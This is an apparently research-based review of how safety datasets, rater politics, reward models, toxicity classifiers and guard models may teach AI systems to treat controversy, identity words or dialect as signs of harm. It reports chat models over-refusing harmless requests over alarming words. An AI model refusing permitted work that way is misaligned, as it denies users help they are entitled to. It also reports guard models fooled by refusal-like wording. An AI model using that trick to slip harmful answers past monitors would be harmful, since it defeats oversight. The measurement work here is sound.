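|---|---|
| Safe | 148,892 |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 |
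| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 26,778 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,735 |

The politics label appears on about 5.5% of the unsafe ratings. One rating can carry several labels, and each question-and-answer pair received a little over three ratings on average. Some of the hate speech and discrimination presumably concerns political subjects too, so the share involving politics is probably higher.

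The table gives no matching figure for safe examples. A political question with a balanced answer counts as "safe", so the politics label appears only on unsafe examples. Measuring how strongly controversy predicts harm in BeaverTails would require sorting the safe examples by subject. The result still might not apply to ordinary political requests, because the questions came from collections meant to provoke a model.

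CatQA is more lopsided because all of its questions are harmful. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) built it from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited in their policies. It has 550 questions, 50 in each of 11 categories, one of which is political campaigning. The steering paper later had GPT-4 make a harmless version of each question with as few changes as possible. A question about using disinformation to promote polarization became one about using information to promote understanding and unity. The new question doesn't involve taking a side, so it would do little to teach a model that arguing for one side is acceptable.

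A developer who wanted to balance a training set would have plenty of harmless controversial questions to choose from. *DELPHI* (2023) took questions from Quora, a public question-and-answer site, and used a language model to score how controversial they were. The model gave 20,646 questions the highest score, more than the 16,851 distinct questions of all kinds in BeaverTails, though some of the 20,646 may be harmful.

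The closest thing to a count from a finished chat model comes from OLMo 3, whose post-training data is public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to classify samples of that data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| OLMo 3 training data | Texts classified | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
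|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining set | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Worked examples | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The imbalance in the worked examples may be larger than the table shows. When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles, it missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones.

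The effect on refusals depends on how many of these texts are refusals, which was not measured. If nearly all of them are ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and harmful requests are split evenly between the two sides, right-leaning content would have a likelihood ratio about six times that of left-leaning content. A model that used politics as a cue would then refuse right-leaning requests more often. But the lean could also be in the replies, in which case we could learn little from the counts about which requests the model learned to refuse.

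### Whose judgement of harm?

Raters' own politics can affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. More conservative raters tended to rate the five posts with anti-Black content as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation between raters that politics accounts for, about 14% and 19%. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated more strongly with the ratings (−0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism).

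Two of the five posts are close to political complaints. In one, the writer asks "Where is white history month?" In the other, the writer says they don't get government benefits just for being white. Raters who disagree about such posts may be disagreeing about what separates political opinion from harm. If so, a majority vote would settle a political question without anyone intending it.

A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning was not a significant predictor. Across the two studies, conservatives gave higher toxicity ratings to vulgar posts and to posts in African American English, so they were not uniformly more lenient.

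Evidence from chat models is even weaker. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers from a model without safety filtering to questions involving gender. Politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, although men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the answers about 28% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. Members of each political group also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

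Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings. The models trained on liberal ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative ratings. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) reports a similar effect in models trained on labels that Republican, Democratic or independent raters gave to comments on LGBTQ+ news. However, those models agreed with one another more than the raters did, so training passed on the political differences but also weakened them.

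The questions that raters answer may matter more than the raters' politics. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings from 104 Americans, who each judged all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. About 14% of the conversations were political. One of the 16 safety questions concerned political affiliations, which the paper explains as "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic". If a rater answered "yes" to any of the 16, that rater's overall score for the conversation was unsafe. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore both mark a conversation about abortion as unsafe because the topic is controversial, even if neither objected to anything the chatbot said.

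Their paper analyses the overall ratings, but the public data includes the answers to each question, so anyone could check how often the question about controversy was the only one to get a "yes". This would directly measure how often raters counted controversy alone as harm.

Aroyo and colleagues recorded the raters' race, gender and age, but not their politics. A follow-up, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that race or gender alone had little effect on safety ratings, but their combination had a large effect. For example, white women reported more unsafe conversations than white men, but Asian women reported fewer than Asian men.

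In-house safety experts were much stricter than raters from the public. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" where most public raters chose "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer that relies on its own safety staff could get many more "unsafe" labels than one that pays members of the public. It isn't clear whether political conversations make up an unusual share of the disputed 30%.

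### Political slant in reward models

A political slant in the ratings could pass into a reward model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for such a slant in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They generated 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and written to be similar in style and length. All three open reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, but the direction varied by topic. In their regression, a right-leaning statement scored about 1.4 points lower than a left-leaning one on climate change and about 0.1 points higher on taxation.

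Ratings by left-leaning people could explain this, so Fulay and colleagues tested whether opinions were necessary by training their own reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They trained three sizes of the base model Pythia on each of four datasets, which included science questions, facts from Wikipedia and simple facts about the world. Political examples made up less than 1% of three datasets and about 2% of the fourth, and the researchers removed the ones they found. Left-leaning statements still got higher average scores than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap was usually larger in the larger models.

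They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning ones might share a feature of style, such as more negative words. If so, a simple model based only on short runs of words should show the same slant. It did for only one of the four datasets, so style can't explain most of the result.

Pretraining is another possible source. Pythia learned from The Pile, a collection in which Ceron and colleagues classified 4.5% of sampled texts as left-leaning and 1.8% as right-leaning. But when they asked the largest Pythia model for its views, it slightly favoured restrictive migration policy, so a model's views don't simply match the balance of its training texts. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of training, such as harmlessness, overlap with left-leaning principles. However, the slant on taxation went the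 other way, which fits poorly with that argument.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used a different method and found a less clear pattern. She had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of people. The scores most closely matched the answers of people from the American South who had less formal education, and poorly matched those of groups with more extreme political views. Two of the seven models were among the three that had favoured left-leaning statements in the earlier study.

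Both results can be true. Fulay and colleagues measured which of two opposing statements a reward model scores higher, whereas Elle measured which group's spread of answers the scores most resemble. If a reward model scored every answer about equally, its scores would most resemble the answers of an evenly divided group, whatever that group's politics.

Neither study shows that reward models cause unequal refusals. During training, a reward model compares different answers to the same request, so a slant matters only if it changes whether an essay beats a refusal. In the standard formula, the probability that raters would prefer the essay is

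P = 1 / (1 + e^−(essay's score − refusal's score))

In an invented example, a refusal scores 0.7 whether the request is for a left-wing or a right-wing essay. The left-wing essay scores 1.0 and beats the refusal 57% of the time, while an equally good right-wing essay scores 0.5 and beats it only 45% of the time. Training would then favour writing the left-wing essay and refusing to write the right-wing one. If the refusal scored 0.2 instead, both essays would beat it more than half the time, and the same slant would cause no refusals.

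Reward models seem to differ in how they score non-answers. One of Elle's tests, which looks for social stereotypes, includes "unknown" as an answer option. One reward model never gave that option its highest score, while another tended to prefer it. The missing experiment is to have reward models score a good essay and a refusal for each side of many disputes, then check whether the gap between the two scores depends on the side.

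### Rules against taking sides and rules against helping

Developers can deliberately make controversy relevant through written rules. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewards answers that better match the character traits it has chosen for the model. Most of the political traits it has published restrict the model's own opinions, but one restricts what the model will write for a user.

| Trait, in brief | What it restricts |
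|---|---|
| Avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues | The model's opinions |
| Give no sign of being conservative or liberal | The model's opinions |
| Give no personal views on abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration or social justice | The model's opinions |
| Don't push people to challenge their perspectives | Unrequested persuasion |
| Write no rhetoric that could unduly alter political views, sow division or serve as political advertising | Help for the user |

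A model can follow a rule against taking sides and still write a one-sided essay on request, much as a speechwriter can draft a speech without agreeing with it. But a refusal also satisfies the rule. If the scoring used in training doesn't account for the user's request for an argument, a persuasive essay could be treated as a partisan stance and score lower than a refusal or a two-sided summary.

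The rule about giving the best case for most viewpoints works against a link between controversy and harm. Anthropic's models refused only a few per cent of political requests in the company's own tests, so the traits evidently did not teach them to refuse politics in general. The traits could still affect how models respond to requests for campaign material, since the last trait in the table restricts help with those.

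OpenAI's condition that answers to political questions must not promote an agenda is similarly ambiguous. The essay against the Affordable Care Act is fine if "agenda" means only the model's own, but it may violate the condition if the word also covers the user's.

### What developers have not published

Of the three model families that Ceron and colleagues examined, only OLMo 3 had public data for every stage of training. For ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders can read the published rules, but they can't count the political requests among the examples of refusals, read everything that raters were told, or compare the reward for an essay with the reward for a refusal. The public datasets are a poor substitute, since a company may have used none of them, or may have added thousands of harmless political requests to correct the balance.

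A developer could show whether controversy correlates with harm in its training data by publishing six numbers: the counts of harmful and harmless requests for each side of political disputes and for uncontroversial subjects. It would not have to release any harmful requests.

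## What did toxicity classifiers learn instead of toxicity?

Researchers have made similar counts for toxicity classifiers, an older type of program that websites use to find abusive comments. From 2017 on, several groups showed that these classifiers reacted to words that often appear in abuse, such as "gay", and to the dialect of many Black Americans.

### Why "gay" raised the score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google company, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion.

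The classifier gives each comment a score. Training raises the score for toxic comments and lowers it for harmless ones. A website can then choose a threshold and either remove the comments that score above it or send them to a moderator.

Early versions gave a high score to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the share was the same in the training set, Dixon and colleagues' counts give these approximate likelihood ratios:

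| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 3% | 0.5% | 13 |
| Homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 6 |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| White | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.6 |

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted 868 comments containing "gay" in the data that Dixon and colleagues released, and 57.4% of them were toxic. As in the invented example with sides A and B, the problem would have arisen even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) points out that the affected words name groups that people frequently attack.

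People argue about feminism at least as much as about homosexuality, yet "feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. One word is weak evidence, but it suggests that a word can name a controversial subject without becoming a sign of toxicity.

The classifier was also sensitive to length. Toxic comments tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" may have received a high toxicity score partly because it has only five words. A celebrity's name could also affect the score. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. Politicians' names could plausibly have a similar effect.

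### Dialect, and labels that were wrong

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity tool, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English, and speakers of the dialect don't find the second one toxic.

Researchers studied two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000, and used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In the smaller set, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each set. The one trained on the smaller set wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with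 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. For the classifier trained on the larger set, the error rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

To test whether the raters' labels were part of the problem, Sap and colleagues paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets. When told nothing about dialect, the workers said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the drop may come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, but if even part of it is genuine, many of the original labels were wrong.

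Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in simple classifiers they trained on five sets of labelled tweets, one for each set. They ran each classifier on samples of other tweets, grouped by whether the author's language resembled that of Black or white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier gave a negative label such as "hate" or "sexism" significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the five sets, and the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets for sexism about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

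The millions of tweets in the comparison were unlabelled, so some of the gap could have come from real differences in how often people used abusive words. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only tweets that contained the same word, and the gap usually shrank. Among tweets containing "bitch", one classifier still labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing a variant of the n-word, another classifier labelled 58% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones.

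These findings concern words and dialect rather than subjects. The closest evidence on subjects comes from *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020), which sorted the tweets in the largest of the five datasets by topic. Some topics were both strongly associated with African American English and unusually likely to be labeled "abusive".

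### Harmless sentences with hateful words

Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts like these. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test meant to expose them. It has 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, and most of the harmless cases are small edits of hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" from "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked every case, and the researchers kept only those that at least four labeled as intended.

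They tested Perspective and two versions of Google's language model BERT that they had trained on the two sets of tweets Sap and colleagues studied. The table gives the percentage of harmless cases that each program correctly judged not hateful.

| Harmless cases | Example | BERT, smaller set | BERT, larger set | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful statement negated | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
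| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Group mentioned neutrally | "We are a group of [group]." | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Group praised | "I love immigrants." | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Abuse of groups outside the definition | "Death to all capitalists." | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 |
| Swearing that attacks no group | "F*cking hell, what a day." | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

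By December 2020, when Röttger and colleagues tested it, Perspective handled most neutral mentions of a group correctly. But it almost always misclassified sentences that put a group's name next to violent words in order to reject the violence. A chat model with the same fault might refuse to help someone write a speech against a hateful slogan because the request quotes the slogan.

The last row shows that even these classifiers could learn not to treat a strong cue as decisive. They almost never flagged harmless swearing, and Perspective also caught every case of hate expressed with a swear word. A fourth program, SiftNinja, did well on most kinds of harmless sentence, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It missed 91% of the hateful cases, yet it would have ranked first on a test made up entirely of harmless sentences.

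"Death to all capitalists" counts as harmless on this test only because Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse of protected groups, such as those based on race, religion or disability. Political and economic groups fall outside that definition. A program that flags the sentence is marked wrong, although many moderators would want to remove the sentence.

### What the repairs achieved

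Dixon and colleagues repaired their classifier by adding 4,620 harmless passages to its training data. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, contained the over-represented words, and were matched to the comments by length. They didn't need raters to label the passages because encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic; in a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything".

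For each identity word, they measured how far its false alarm rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, so most of the unevenness remained, and overall performance on ordinary comments barely changed. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, the total rose slightly, so the choice of passages mattered.

Another approach is to change the identity word in a sentence and compare the scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". The paper turns such comparisons into a measure of fairness and proposes three ways to improve it, including "blindness", which keeps the classifier from using the identity word. However, changing the word sometimes changes how insulting a sentence is, and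 then the scores should differ.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* instead gives the existing comments different weights in training, so it needs no new ones. For "gay" to stop predicting toxicity, each harmless comment containing it would have to count about 13 times as much as each toxic one. On three datasets, this reduced the bias about as well as methods that change the data.

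These methods assume that the labels are right. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested such methods on dialect, where many labels are probably wrong. One method trains a crude classifier, which uses only the estimated dialect, alongside the full one. The crude classifier accounts for the link between dialect and toxicity, so training gives the full one less of a push to learn it. The researchers then discard the crude one. Another method trains only on the third of the examples that are hardest for a model, because a spurious cue is more likely to give the right answer on easy examples.

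For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also corrected some labels. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rewrite toxic tweets from African American English into the English typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% on average.

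| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | All tweets by Black authors flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a crude dialect classifier | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on only the hardest third of the data reduced false alarms, but the classifier then flagged Black authors 1.8 times as often as white authors, up slightly from 1.7 times before. Correcting about an eighth of the labels worked best, though the ratio was still 1.5. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's rewrites to correct labels in a real system. They meant the experiment only to show that better labels can achieve more than clever training methods can with bad ones.

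The same would presumably apply to refusals. If raters follow rules like those in BeaverTails, which treat a strong political opinion as unsafe, a developer would have to change the rules and relabel the answers. Adding more harmless political requests would help only if the raters labelled the answers differently.

### Left-wing and right-wing speech

There is much less evidence on politics than on race or sexuality. The most direct test would compare how often a classifier flags harmless posts by left-wing and right-wing writers. None of the following experiments makes exactly this comparison, but they come close in different ways.

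In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2023) tested OpenAI's moderation classifier as it was in January 2023. He inserted 356 negative adjectives into 19 sentence templates, which gave 6,764 insults for each group. The same insults got higher hate scores when they were about liberals than about conservatives, and about Democrats than about Republicans. The differences were modest. The choice of group explained about 7% of the variation in scores among the ideological labels and 2% among the party labels.

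Rozado's result concerns insults about political groups, so it doesn't show how the classifier treated ordinary opinions held by their members. Since nearly every sentence was abusive, the lower scores for conservatives mean the classifier was more likely to miss abuse of them, which is a different error from flagging a harmless conservative argument.

The political lean of the training text can also affect what a classifier catches. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) further trained copies of the language model RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then trained each copy to detect hate speech. The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones tended to be better at detecting hate against men and white people.

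*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes another experiment, in which Wich and colleagues varied only the harmless examples. They collected tweets from left-wing, right-wing and neutral political sources, treated them all as non-toxic, and trained a classifier with each set. The classifier trained with right-wing tweets did worse than the other two on F1, a measure that reflects both missed abuse and false alarms. So the political source of the harmless examples can affect performance, but an F1 score doesn't show which kind of error increased or whose posts it affected.

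More recent models can change their standards in response to instructions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested how language models detect hate speech while playing a left-wing or right-wing character. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts when playing the left-wing character, whichever side the posts attacked. Two larger models became more sensitive to hate against their character's side. Because these differences came from the instructions, we can infer little from them about what the models do without a character.

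### Moderation tools and guard models today

Commercial moderation services still wrongly flag harmless text that mentions identity groups. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that all the services it tested tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Google's text moderation service wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless statements about some groups in one test set, most often those about Jewish people and disabled people.

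General-purpose chat models can also moderate content. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes tested several systems on 1.3 million sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an older Anthropic model) and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* adds that several models flagged sentences about some groups only when the language was much stronger than in the sentences they flagged about other groups.

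Guard models, the closest modern relatives of toxicity classifiers, are separate classifiers that label requests to a chat model, or its answers, as safe or unsafe. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025), Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found that guard models often relied on keywords that correlated with a label in their training data, and that their performance dropped significantly when the keywords changed.

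Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied a shortcut that leads to the opposite error, passing something harmful. One widely used training set contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". This pattern arises naturally because developers often collect safe answers from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't. The set therefore has no example of an answer that sounds like a refusal but contains harmful material.

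Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models by adding refusal-like wording to harmful answers without changing the rest. The guards then classified as safe some answers they had correctly flagged before. The effect was strongest in guards trained on lopsided data. It was weak in two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe answers, such as explanations of a danger or offers of other help. This is consistent with the training data causing the difference but doesn't prove it, because the guards differed in other ways too. Larger guards were generally less affected than smaller ones from the same family.

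They also reduced the mistake without retraining the whole model, by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components that contributed to it. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that the guards missed because of the added wording fell from 16% to 3% on one test set, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The guards could still recognize genuine refusals, so the shortcut was at least partly separate from that ability.

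Reading a model's internal activations doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes, simple classifiers trained on those activations to detect harmful requests. Their score fell from 1.0 to below 0.1 after the researchers removed the telltale vocabulary, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A score that low means the probes usually ranked harmless requests as more dangerous than harmful ones.

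### Where the comparison with chat models breaks down

A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score or label, while a chat model writes a reply. The chat model can use earlier messages, the user's stated purpose and the developer's instructions, and it can give partial help or ask a question. A learned association that raises a classifier's score might therefore lead a chat model to add a warning rather than refuse. Chat models are also much larger than the early classifiers and learn from far more text, which may make them better at recognizing that "No Muslim deserves to die" is not a threat.

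The comparison is closer if a company puts a guard model in front of its chat model. If the guard blocks a harmless political request, the user may think the chat model refused, even though it never received the request.

Toxicity also differs from harm. A furious argument about abortion may drive people out of a discussion, so a toxicity classifier may be right to give it a high score, but helping a user write the same argument may do no harm. A link between politics and toxicity in comments therefore doesn't imply an equally strong link between politics and harm in chat model requests.

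Bias is harder to identify for political positions than for identity terms. "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" are harmless for the same reason, so a classifier that scores them differently is clearly wrong. Essays for and against higher immigration make different claims and rely on different evidence, so it is harder to decide how similar a model's responses should be. Positions are also harder to find in training data. Dixon and colleagues could find every comment containing the word "gay" with a text search, but a developer who wanted every request that argues against immigration would need a person or another model to read each request and judge which side it takes.

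## Do chat models refuse because of wording, subject or task?

Most known mistakes of toxicity classifiers involve particular words and dialects. A chat model has more to react to in a request. It could decline a harmless political request because of an alarming word, a disputed subject, or a political task such as campaigning. These cues often occur together, but a request can contain just one.

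| Request | Alarming word | Disputed subject | Political task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Summarize the history of abortion law in Texas." | No | Yes | No |
| "Write a leaflet about potholes for my town council campaign." | No | No | Yes |
| "Write a campaign speech about how many people guns kill." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If models use controversy as a cue, they should refuse the second request more often than a similar one about a subject such as the history of bicycle design. They should also refuse more as a subject becomes more disputed, even when the wording is calm and the task is ordinary. Refusing the first or third request would also be a mistake, but controversy would not be the cause.

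### Alarming words

Over-refusal testing began with harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these and a set of unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench followed with about 80,000 requests that a language model had rewritten, including a hard subset of 1,319 called OR-Bench-Hard.

In May 2025, Wu, Li and colleagues reported in *EVOREFUSE* that nine models refused between 0% and 19% of requests from XSTest and between 4% and 27% of those from OR-Bench. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused only one to seven of the 250 XSTest requests (0.4% to 2.8%).

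OR-Bench-Hard still triggers refusals. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of its requests before Claude Opus 5 could answer them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. So about three quarters of the refusals a user would see came from the classifier.

The older and newer scores are only roughly comparable because Wu and colleagues counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase, while the 2026 paper had two other models judge each reply. Across all the tests in the 2026 paper, looking for refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, looking for phrases gave a lower rate than the judges did (7.0% against 11.5%), because the model tends to decline more conversationally.

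A high score on these tests shows that a model refuses alarming-sounding requests, but not that the alarming words are the reason. Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly each word in a request affected whether Llama-3.1-8B refused it. In a request for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", the words "dangerous" and "explode" had especially strong effects. When the researchers replaced them with "bold" and "burst", the model answered. It also refused to say how to "bomb" a test at school but would say how to "fail" one. Across all their requests, the most influential words included "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud".

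The researchers conclude that over-refusal is mainly shortcut learning. The word swaps are good evidence for the individual examples, but the general conclusion is less secure because the researchers created the requests by searching for ones this same model would refuse. One step of the search inserted sensitive words, so such words were likely to turn up in the results. They also instructed the model to refuse anything unsafe during this part of the analysis.

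To decide what the search should insert, they had GPT-4o read 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench and name what might trigger a refusal in each. The list included controversial topics, along with violent words, imaginary scenarios and extreme emotions. But this was GPT-4o's opinion of the requests, and nobody measured how much the controversial topics contributed to refusals.

### How much one word can do

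*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, November 2026) measured the effect of single words more systematically, in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The first experiment added one unrelated alarming word to the end of each of 130 harmful requests that all eight models sometimes answered. Refusals rose by 10 points in the least affected model and by 49 points in the most affected one. The requests were harmful, so the extra refusals weren't mistakes, but a word with no role in the request caused them.

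The second experiment tests something closer to over-refusal. The researchers took harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. When they replaced an unimportant word instead, refusals changed by at most 2 points.

Synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing, so some of this drop could come from changes in what was asked. Zhang and colleagues had two other models check whether each rewritten request still asked for the same thing. One accepted 61% of the rewrites and the other 79%. Among the rewrites that both accepted, refusals fell by only 2 to 16 points. Wording still had an effect, but changes in meaning probably caused a good part of the original 28-point drop.

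Some refusals depended on a phrase such as "what steps" or "without getting caught". Deleting the phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, although it also clearly changed what the user was asking. "What steps" isn't alarming, but it resembles the stock phrases that Xue and colleagues found among their refusal triggers, so the cues for refusal probably include more than frightening words.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked 71,583 words by how far each one moved the internal state of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, towards refusal when added to a harmless request. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest. They then added ten of the highest-ranked words from a second version of the list to 20 harmless requests that the model otherwise almost never refused. With the added words, the model refused between 26% and 58% of the time, depending on the word.

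Those figures are easy to overinterpret because, in nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. If someone asks for a short story and the last word of the message is "pornographic", a model could reasonably conclude that the user wants a pornographic story. It may have misunderstood an odd request rather than ignored its meaning. The same internal measure separated XSTest's harmless uses of "kill" from the harmful ones almost perfectly, so the models were not reacting to the word regardless of context.

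Of the ten words, only "antisemitic" comes up often in ordinary political argument. Zhang and colleagues released the full ranking, so anyone could compare words such as "abortion", "immigration" and "Republican" with "bicycle". That would be an easy first check on whether political words affect these eight models the way alarming words do.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that refusal tracked the actual harm in a request more closely than it tracked alarming wording, although such wording did cause some refusals of harmless requests.

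Alarming words could also make a model appear to react to a subject. Debates about abortion often mention rape and killing, and debates about gun control mention murder and shooting. A model that reacted only to those words would refuse more requests about abortion and guns than about tax rates, even if it had learned nothing about which subjects are controversial.

### Names and groups in early ChatGPT

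An early study of ChatGPT shows how hard it is to separate the subject of a request from its other features. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. They used 10,000 questions from Quora, many of them asked to provoke others or to make a point. The strongest predictors of refusal included "trump", the insult "stupid" and the names of groups, such as "girls", "men", "indians" and "muslims". Questions containing "what are" tended to get an answer.

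Reuter and Schulze give two possible explanations for the link between the word "trump" and refusals. ChatGPT may have been inclined to refuse questions about controversial figures, or people might ask more objectionable questions about them. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require an experiment that changes the name but keeps the rest of the question the same.

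The predictions were also not very accurate. In the researchers' hand-checked sample of about 400 sincere and 600 insincere questions, ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere ones and 53% of the insincere ones. A program that always predicted that ChatGPT would answer would have been right about 69% of the time. The classifier that produced the list of words was right 73.9% of the time, about 5 points better, so single words accounted for a small part of what ChatGPT did.

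The researchers' definition of refusal was also broad. It included replies that answered a more acceptable question and replies that contradicted an assumption in the question. If a user asks why all members of some group are stupid, a reply that they aren't would count as a refusal. That alone could move the names of groups up the list.

### Repeating Wikipedia

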